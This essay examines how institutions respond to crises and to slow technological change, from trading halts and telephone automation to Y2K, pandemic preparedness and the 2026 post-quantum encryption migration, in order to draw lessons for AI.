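Regulators changed the rules in stages. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In November regulators banned the placeholder offers that had produced the absurd prices, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. In 2013 they began replacing these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades at prices too far from the average of the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

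They also revised the rules for halting the whole market. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 pm now stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The market reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as investors realised what the pandemic would do to the economy. Trading stopped and restarted as the rules required, and no fall reached 13%. A group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had worked as intended. It found no sign that traders had rushed to sell as the market neared the threshold, a common fear about such rules.

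The market kept falling despite the halts, and by 23 March the S&P 500 had lost about a third of its value since February. It recovered after the Federal Reserve promised enormous support and Congress agreed on a relief law. A 15-minute pause can help when buyers are briefly scarce, but in March 2020 investors had good reasons to sell.

Badly designed halts can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China began pausing trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ending it for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that investors who saw the first halt hurried to sell before the second. On 7 January trading lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. The American price bands also caused problems on 24 August 2015, when they triggered more than 1,200 halts, many of them in funds that traders could not value while the shares inside them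 were also halted.

### Acting without a new decision

In all three episodes, the quickest useful action relied on something already in place. British ministers used an old public health law, American regulators used the 1991 exception, and the futures exchange used a program. Passing a new law would have taken days at best, and the crash was over in minutes.

However, legal authority was not enough. Ministers had the power to close schools but no plan for teaching pupils at home. The Federal Reserve could lend to Silicon Valley Bank, but the bank had never practised borrowing quickly. A test loan before the crisis would have revealed the problem with little effort.

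Deposit insurance is also an automatic rule. A customer with $40,000 in an American bank has no reason to join a run, because the insurance fund will cover the deposit whatever causes the bank to fail. Officials do not have to decide anything during the panic, and the promise of coverage prevents some panics. But insured customers have little reason to avoid a reckless bank, so supervisors have to monitor banks for them.

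An exchange can let a computer halt trading because an unnecessary halt wastes 15 minutes. Few people would want a formula to order a lockdown, since they would lose weeks of schooling and wages if it was unnecessary. Governments could still make less disruptive steps automatic. Once hospital admissions reached a set number, ministers could be required to meet the next day, publish their data and start hiring contact tracers, but they would still decide whether to impose a lockdown.

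Automatic rules also prevent delays caused by officials wanting more evidence before they do something unpopular. The bank's supervisors and the British governments both waited for more evidence, and it came in the form of serious harm.

### Why these cases may mislead

These episodes are famous because they went badly, so they make speed look more valuable than it is. The British government prepared for a severe influenza pandemic in 2009 and bought tens of millions of vaccine doses, but the disease turned out to be mild. Most of the 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023 survived, mainly by borrowing. An official who studied only Covid-19 and Silicon Valley Bank would conclude that every alarming sign deserves an immediate, drastic response. To judge how often such a response is warranted, we would also need to count the outbreaks that died out and the troubled banks that recovered quietly.

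The harm was also familiar in each case. Doctors knew what an epidemic was, regulators had closed hundreds of banks, and exchanges had designed trading halts after the crash of 1987. Each group could measure the harm in deaths, withdrawals or prices, though sometimes with a delay. An automatic rule needs a measure like these. If pupils gradually lose the ability to write because a program does it for them, their school has no comparable measure, and its teachers might argue for years about whether anything is wrong.

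## What happened when technology changed work and institutions over decades?

Most new technologies have taken decades to change how people work. Thomas Edison's company began selling electricity from a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half by about 1919, and factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

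### Electric factories

In the 1980s many economists wondered why computers had raised measured productivity so little. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David answered by comparing the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument, this barely raised productivity. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Without heavy shafts to support, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them.

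Owners of old steam factories had a good reason to delay switching to electricity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while an electric one costs $70,000 a year to run plus $50,000 a year for the new building and motors. An owner who switched would spend $20,000 more a year. But a new business has to pay for a building either way, and if a new steam factory also costs $50,000 a year to pay for, the electric one is $30,000 a year cheaper. New and growing industries therefore electrified first, while others waited for their old buildings to wear out.

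David later offered more evidence, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, against sceptics who argued that computers and electricity had little in common. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, as the comparison would suggest, but the boom lasted only about a decade.

### Telephone operators

Connecting telephone calls was a much narrower job than running a factory, but automating it took even longer. By the early 1890s, inventors had built a machine that connected calls when the caller turned a dial. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began recommending such machines to its local companies only in 1917. Dial telephones made up 32% of its network in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978.

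Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay in automating telephone exchanges to the many connections between operators' work and the rest of the business. Before converting an exchange, a local company usually spent two to three years getting regulators' approval, handing out dial telephones and drawing up new numbers and directories. In addition, the switching machines were profitable only in larger markets until the technology improved.

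For telephone operators, the change was sudden. Once everything was ready, engineers switched an exchange over to dialing in a few minutes. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company archives and old newspapers to date the changeover in 261 small and medium-sized cities. The number of young women working as operators there immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Nationally, the share of telephones with dials rose by less than three percentage points a year in the 1930s, so the change would have looked gradual from the national figure alone.

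Feigenbaum and Gross followed the women who had these jobs from one census to the next to find out what happened to them. This is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees that descendants had posted on a genealogy site. They traced about 27,000 operators and compared those in converted cities with operators elsewhere, and with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods.

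Among operators over 25, those in converted cities were about seven percentage points less likely to be working at the next census. Operators of any age who were still working were about ten points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey from the time, 18 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had another job with the telephone company a year later, and 33 had found work elsewhere, many of them after unemployment and for lower wages.

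Young women who entered the labour market later did about as well as they would have without the machines. The table shows the clearest changes in the jobs of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired from.

| Occupation | Change in share of the group's jobs |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 points |
| Waitress | +0.81 points |
| Typist or secretary | +0.52 points |
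| Beautician | +0.12 points |

Most of the new typing and secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Doctors, for example, began hiring stenographers to take notes on patients. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that some employers had already wanted these workers but could not compete with the telephone company for them.

The evidence for a full recovery is less precise than it seems. The estimated change in the share of young women with jobs is almost exactly zero, but its 95% range runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9. The switch eliminated operator jobs equal to only 0.66% of the group. If nobody had found a replacement job, the share would have fallen by about that much, which is just inside the range.

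In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the switch. Recovery seems to have depended on other employers wanting to hire. A displaced operator in the 1920s could become a typist because offices were growing. If AI reduces demand for call-centre staff, typists and bookkeepers at the same time, displaced workers may find it much harder to get another job.

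### The China shock

China's entry into world markets is a useful comparison because economists have spent two decades following the places it affected. The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the following year. In what economists call the China shock, cheap imports then badly hurt American makers of furniture, textiles and many other goods.

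*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. Import competition levelled off in 2010, but employment and income were still lower in the more exposed zones in 2019. Over the whole period, greater import competition reduced the share of people with manufacturing jobs by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total decline.

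These workers mostly did not find other jobs or move away, contrary to what standard economic theory suggests. Autor and colleagues estimate that for every 100 manufacturing jobs lost to the imports, total employment fell by about 86. Low-wage workers also lost more of their earnings than others did. Shoppers everywhere gained from cheaper goods, but a substantial fraction of commuting zones still ended up poorer than before, even by generous estimates of that gain.

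A national average can hide losses like these. If the employment rate falls by seven percentage points in a tenth of the country and rises by half a point everywhere else, the national rate falls by only a quarter of a point, which could look like an ordinary bad year.

Autor and colleagues compare places, so they can measure how much worse the exposed places did than others, but not how many jobs the whole country lost. Coastal cities may have gained service jobs partly because of trade with China, but those jobs did little for a 50-year-old furniture maker who stayed in North Carolina.

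*Places versus People*, published in 2025 by the same economists and two colleagues, tracked individual workers as well as places. After 2010, exposed areas gained back more jobs than they had lost. However, the new jobs, often in low-paid services, went mainly to people who had been too young to work when the shock began, and few former factory workers benefited. A labour market can therefore recover within a generation even though many of the people who lost their jobs never do. Much the same happened to the telephone operators and the young women who came after them.

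The furniture and textile factories affected by trade often dominated small towns, while the office jobs that AI is most likely to affect are more common in large cities with many kinds of employer. Those cities might adjust more easily, but a small town with one big call centre would have the same problem as a furniture town.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

Americans have also prepared for mass unemployment that never came. McGee's *Confronting Automation* recounts an "automation panic" that gripped the press and the public in the mid-1960s. Computers had begun to control assembly lines and do some secretarial work, and people feared that these machines would soon replace millions of workers, including managers.

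Congress responded by creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment was about 5.0% when President Johnson signed the law in August 1964. It was 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966. A contemporary review in The New York Review of Books said the commission was meant to dispel "the specter of technological unemployment", but by the time it reported, the improving economy had already eased most of that fear.

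The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general, and that unemployment depends mainly on total spending in the economy. A large tax cut in 1964 and then the Vietnam War had raised that spending. The commission nevertheless recommended a guaranteed minimum income and half a million public service jobs for people who had not benefited from the boom, but Congress adopted neither proposal.

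The failure of this alarm is a reason to be cautious about the present one, but it is only one case, and the machines then were far less capable. A computer in 1964 could print a payroll but not answer a customer's letter. The national unemployment rate also did not reflect some of the damage. Coal mining lost more than half its jobs during the 1950s, partly because of new machinery, and many Appalachian mining towns were still poor when the commission reported.

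### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They do not expect the effects to be small, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. Many of the economists who forecast modest growth from AI gave this gradual pace as their reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into a product, people learn to use the product, and companies, professions and laws adapt to it. Each stage takes time, and better AI mainly speeds up the first two. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not causing the delay. For example, lawyers who draft documents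 faster still have to wait for a court date.

Organisations can keep old technology for decades. The follow-up essay gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of predictive software in decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

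Much of their argument is about the difference between having access to AI and relying on it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan put the share of American adults using generative AI at 40%, but estimated that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

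### Why AI might spread faster

Electrification depended heavily on new buildings, but customers rarely need new buildings to use AI. An accountant can use a chatbot on an old laptop. AI does require enormous data centres, but a few companies can build them for everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, but they think this speeds up diffusion only slightly because habits and organisations take much longer to change.

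AI has also gained users faster than they suggested. They argued that ChatGPT's early growth was misleading because, in the year after its first rush, it only doubled from 100 million users to 200 million. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, six times as many. Growth therefore didn't stall once the curious early users had signed up, but this doesn't show that employers have reorganised anything, since many of these people may only use AI once a week for something minor, such as finding a recipe.

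AI can help people adopt it, which earlier technologies could not do. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and then explain the new procedure to the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. AI can also help people start new companies, which, as with electrification, have no old procedures to replace. It might therefore spread as new firms take customers from established ones. This would be harder in medicine or banking, where a new company needs licences.

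The most far-reaching reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that today's estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that better software cannot remove obstacles outside the software, such as regulation or the need to run slow experiments.

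In 2025 they also wrote that AI was nowhere close to improving itself in this way, and acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if it did. That claim looks weaker now that AI completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, but their argument about hospitals and courts doesn't depend on it.

The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI starts slowly, as electricity did, that does not prove it will follow the same course afterwards. But oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

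### Jobs and AI use in late 2026

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence of slow change than it first appears. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

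One economist quoted by Rainey called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. If so, employers should be raising pay to compete for workers, yet wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. AI doesn't obviously explain the job losses either. The largest loss was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where chatbots do little of the work, and retirement or lower immigration can also shrink a workforce.

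Employers attribute few layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it excludes any hiring they avoided by using AI. Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, but a laid-off graphic designer can seldom retrain quickly as an electrician.

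If companies mainly stop hiring, young people will suffer first. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. This would reverse the pattern among telephone operators, where older workers lost most. Other economists suspect that higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies explain much of the fall, and the survey by Hartley and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on job postings.

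Businesses adopting AI so far resemble the factories that bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts. A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in the same Fortune article. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

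Call centres are a harder test for the slow view, because answering customers' questions is one of the jobs AI does best. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, estimates that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen by roughly 2% a year, slow enough for employers to manage by not replacing people who leave. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

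The Philippine contact-centre and outsourcing industry, however, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Companies may still be moving work there from richer countries while AI takes over some of it.

### Observations that would favour each side

Early figures fit both views because most technologies spread along an S-shaped curve, where the odds of use (the share of people who use the technology divided by the share who don't) grow at a steady rate. Between 1930 and 1940, the odds for dial telephones doubled about every six years, although the Depression slowed AT&T down. If daily AI use at work spread at that rate, it would rise from 16% to 60% in about 18 years.

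Gallup's figure for daily use a year earlier was 10%. If the odds of daily use keep growing at that year's rate, daily use will reach 60% in less than four years. One year of survey data is too little to rely on, and using AI every day is not the same as reorganising a company around it. But the two dates, roughly 2030 and 2044, are far enough apart that a few more years of surveys should help show which is more accurate.

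The table suggests other observations that could do so. The thresholds are judgements.

| | Would favour slow change | Would favour fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting an effect of AI on profit | Still about 37% in 2028 | More than half by 2028 |
| Call-centre employment | Keeps falling by a few per cent a year | Falls by a fifth in one year |
| Established companies | Adopt AI gradually and keep their customers | Lose customers quickly to new firms built around AI |
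| Displaced office workers | Find similar work in other occupations | Find that those occupations are shrinking too |

New capabilities are a poor test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly. One reason, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, is that the tasks easiest to turn into a benchmark tend to be the least like real professional work. But according to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. Whether today's AI agents meet that standard depends on how well they handle work that is messier than writing software, such as rearranging a family's travel after a cancelled flight.

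The national unemployment rate is also a poor test, because it could stay near 4% while a few towns lost their main employer. Employment records by town, age and occupation would show such losses sooner, and would also show whether the people who lost jobs were getting the new ones.

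## Does preparing in advance pay?

When preparation prevents a disaster, it is hard to prove that the disaster would otherwise have happened. A family that replaces its old wiring and never has a fire can't tell whether the new wiring prevented one or the old wiring would never have caused one.

Comparing rewired houses with other houses can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that houses with dangerous wiring have a 2% chance of fire each year, and that replacing the wiring halves the risk. Houses with sound wiring have a 0.5% chance, and their owners don't replace it. The rewired houses then burn twice as often as the others (1% against 0.5%), so rewiring looks harmful although it prevents half the fires. The comparison can also make rewiring look more effective than it is, because people who rewire may be more cautious in general, for example about blowing out candles.

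The same thing happens with countries, since those that prepare most are often richer, older or more exposed to the danger.

### The year 2000 problem

Programmers used to store years as two digits to save memory, so a program might read 2000 as 1900. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion finding and repairing such programs. Worldwide estimates started at about $300 billion.

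Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. American intelligence agencies could not use data from some spy satellites for several hours. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages for months and told more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These failures show that the Year 2000 bug was real and could hurt people, but not how many more failures there would have been without the repairs.

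The economist John Quiggin pointed to those who had spent little on preparing for Y2K. Italy started late and Russia did little, yet neither had serious trouble. An estimated 1.5 million American small businesses made no repairs, yet on the first working day of 2000 the Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number.

This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but not that all of it was. Russia relied less on computers than the United States did, and countries that started late could use software that American companies had already repaired. A corner shop can also write receipts by hand for a day while someone fixes the till, which a bank with millions of accounts cannot do.

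A programme of checks can pay for itself and still be far too large. Suppose a company has 50 computer programs that would stop its factory if they failed, and 950 that its staff could repair after a failure. Checking the 50 costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of losses. Checking the rest costs $9 million and prevents $2 million. Checking everything therefore costs $10 million and saves $22 million, but the company would have been $7 million better off checking only the 50. Managers had little reason to stop there, because they could lose their jobs over a failure and hardly anyone lost a job for checking too much.

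### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new influenza virus that resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested it had infected as many as 230 others at the base. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. Officials stopped it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

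The new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had gone wrong. Their 1978 report, *The Swine Flu Affair*, criticised officials for deciding too much too soon, not for taking the threat seriously. Making a vaccine takes months, so the government had to order it in the spring to have any by the autumn, but it could have decided later whether to inject everyone. One of its scientific advisers had asked what evidence would justify moving from storing the vaccine to using it, but nobody pursued the question.

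Neustadt and Fineberg also found that the experts were overconfident, that they gave the president no numerical probability of a pandemic, and that officials set no conditions for reconsidering the plan. Winter in the southern hemisphere then passed without an outbreak, which was a good reason to think again, but the programme went ahead.

If officials had stored the vaccine and waited, the false alarm would have wasted money without making anyone ill. In a real pandemic, however, the virus could have spread widely before enough people were immune. The government could have reduced the delay by delivering the vaccine to clinics beforehand and agreeing on what would trigger injections, such as an outbreak in a second place.

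### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first and the UK second. Both then had some of the highest Covid-19 death counts in the world, and several early studies found that better-prepared countries had reported at least as many deaths as others.

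Those comparisons were seriously flawed because Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries, and because poor countries recorded a smaller share of their deaths. Suppose the disease kills 5% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. A country where 20% of people are over 65 will have 10,800 deaths for every million infections, while one where 3% are will have 2,470. If the younger country records only a quarter of its deaths, it will report about 620. Even if good preparation halves the older country's infections, that country will still report almost nine times as many deaths as the younger one.

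Researchers who adjusted for differences between countries, such as age, have reached different conclusions about whether countries with higher preparedness scores fared better. In *The Lancet* in 2022, a large group of researchers compared 177 countries, adjusting for age and other differences, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number.

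That result depends on the model used to estimate excess deaths. The link disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Researchers have to model deaths in many poor countries because most are not registered. Several members of Ledesma's team had also worked on the index.

A score may also measure the wrong thing. Countries earn points for having a laboratory network or a legal power, but a country can have both and use them late, as the UK did in 2020.

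### South Korea and the UK

South Korea prepared after handling an outbreak badly. In May 2015 a traveller brought home MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. It spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals.

Afterwards the government gave its disease-control agency a higher rank and more investigators. Parliament let officials use phone and bank-card records to trace infected people's movements, and regulators became able to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 officials practised their response to an imaginary case in which a family caught an unknown pneumonia in China.

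On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of Covid-19, officials asked test manufacturers to start work, and they approved the first test eight days later. By mid-March, laboratories had tested more than 250,000 people. South Korea recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths in 2020, while the UK, with a population about 30% larger, recorded more than 70,000.

The reforms cannot explain all of that difference. South Koreans remembered MERS, many already wore masks, and the country's only land border is closed. Canada had also had a frightening coronavirus outbreak, SARS, in 2003, but it did much worse than South Korea in 2020. The reforms are easier to connect with the speed of testing, because emergency approval in eight days depended on a procedure that did not exist in 2015. Tracing also reduced patients' privacy, because officials published their movements in such detail that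 neighbours could sometimes identify them.

Before Covid-19, the UK had prepared mainly for influenza. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a virus that spreads widely from people without symptoms (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*). The government had spent £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu, which does not work against Covid-19. In its 2011 strategy, it assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to large-scale testing and tracing.

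The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It was reasonable to fear influenza, which had caused every respiratory pandemic in the previous century, but the UK bought too much that would help only against influenza. South Korea's test approvals and contact tracers, by contrast, were useful against a virus that behaved quite differently from MERS.

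Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for AI crises in the same general way, by asking which capabilities would help in many different scenarios. The choice of scenarios can still bias the answer, and they note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism. In their own pilot, which covered power grabs, loss of control over AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks, they rated mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries as the most widely useful capabilities. But they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the ranking is mainly illustrative.

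### Floods, storms and earthquakes

Natural hazards provide much better data, because floods and storms return to the same places. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American nonprofit, estimated that 23 years of federal grants for disaster protection had cost $27 billion and would save about $160 billion, or $6 for every dollar spent. The savings per dollar were about $7 for river floods, $5 for wind and $3 for earthquakes.

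Most of these savings are estimates from models. For each type of project, engineers estimate how often a hazard of a given strength will occur and how much damage it would do with and without the protection. They add up the expected difference in damage over the life of the building, including a money value for deaths and injuries, and give less weight to later savings.

The rate used to discount future savings can determine whether preparation is worthwhile. Suppose raising a house above flood level costs $50,000 and prevents $150,000 of damage in a flood that has a 2% chance of occurring each year. The owner saves an average of $3,000 a year. Discounted at 2.2% a year, 75 years of savings are worth about $110,000 today, more than twice the cost of raising the house. At 7%, they are worth about $43,000, which is less than the cost. The institute mainly used a rate of about 2.2%, while federal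 guidance at the time also called for 7%.

The high ratios also come from projects that officials chose to fund, usually after applicants had shown that the benefits would exceed the costs. The next project funded would probably save less.

Some studies use real losses instead. Florida introduced a stricter statewide building code in 2002, and Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done compared insurance losses for houses built before and after it. They estimated in 2018 that the code had reduced wind damage by up to 72% and saved about $6 for every extra dollar of building costs. All builders had to follow the code, cautious or not, which removes much of the bias that comes from comparing people who choose to prepare with people who don't.

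Bangladesh's experience with cyclones suggests that preparing in advance saves lives. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people there. In 2007 Cyclone Sidr, which was at least as strong, killed about 3,400. In between, the country had built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from door to door. Sidr came ashore partly over mangrove forest, which weakened it, but that can hardly account for an almost hundredfold difference in deaths.

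### Voters reward relief

Voters may not reward spending on disaster preparedness, even when it saves money. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

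The $15 figure is less certain than the finding about votes, because the government did not choose counties at random and a few expensive disasters can strongly affect the estimate. But even if the true figure were $3, politicians would be neglecting a good investment because voters give them no credit for it.

Voters may be reasonable to reward relief more than prevention. A family can see a relief cheque but can't see how much flooding a new drain prevented. If voters rewarded all spending described as prevention, politicians could describe almost any spending that way. Published estimates of avoided losses might help, but only if voters trusted the people who made them.

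### Replacing the internet's encryption

In December 2026, researchers announced a threat to the internet's encryption. Engineers had spent ten years preparing for such a threat but had expected it to come from a different source.

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank first have to agree on a secret key over a connection where others may be listening, and the bank has to prove its identity with a digital signature. Most systems have long done both with RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that rely on mathematical problems ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that exploits the physics of very small particles, could solve them, though nobody has yet built one nearly large enough.

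Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) describes how the replacement began. Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic and has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security services. In 2016 the American standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to propose methods that a quantum computer could not break. It received 82 proposals, which other cryptographers spent years trying to break. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, one of the late-stage candidates, in a weekend on a laptop. NIST chose four methods that year. It published the first three standards on 13 August 2024 and described them as ready for immediate use, according to *NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* (2024).

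Many people asked why anyone should hurry when the quantum computer might be decades away. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems which must keep secrets for a long time have to switch earlier than others. The cryptographer's rule, now called Mosca's inequality, is that data are safe only if

secrecy time + migration time ≤ time until the old system breaks.

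Suppose a hospital has to keep records secret for 20 years, needs eight years to replace its encryption, and uses a system that someone will be able to break 15 years from now. The secrecy and replacement periods add up to 28 years, so the hospital should have started replacing its encryption 13 years ago. A spy can copy the encrypted records as they cross the internet today and store them until the system can be broken. A record sent in year eight, just before the replacement is finished, should stay secret until year 28, but the spy can read it in year 15. Even switching overnight would not protect the records the hospital has already sent.

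Signatures are different because a spy gains little from storing them. A forged signature lets an attacker impersonate a bank only while people still accept the old method. The secrecy time is therefore zero, and the hospital needs only eight of its 15 years. That margin disappears if migration is slow. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects secret American networks, has said new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all of them.

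Governments at first set distant deadlines. In 2022 the American government aimed to finish by 2035. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), that brought the deadline forward for the most important civilian federal systems. They have to use the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

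### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December, three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to accelerate theirs (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

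Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current methods while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the methods. They moved the migration of their own systems from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

British officials confirmed that the discovery was valid but kept their own timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should migrate by the end of 2030. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said of the deadlines, "These aren't optional" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses.

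Preparing for quantum computers turned out to help against AI too. The new cryptographic standards rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say these standards do not share the old methods' weaknesses. Replacing a vulnerable method helps no matter who breaks it or how, whereas the UK's Tamiflu could help only against influenza.

Luck played a part, since AI could have found flaws in the replacements instead, and it has begun to find some. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, although no working system was affected. At the end of November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which uses hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is the basis for two of the three standards from 2024.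 The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice these standards use. The NSA left the standards unchanged.

### What the early start achieved

The table shows how far the migration had got when Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) reviewed it in June.

| | Agreeing on keys | Signatures and certificates |
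|---|---|---|
| Danger if the old method breaks | Spies read traffic they recorded earlier | Attackers impersonate websites or software makers |
| When the new method is needed | Before anyone sends the secret | Before the old method breaks |
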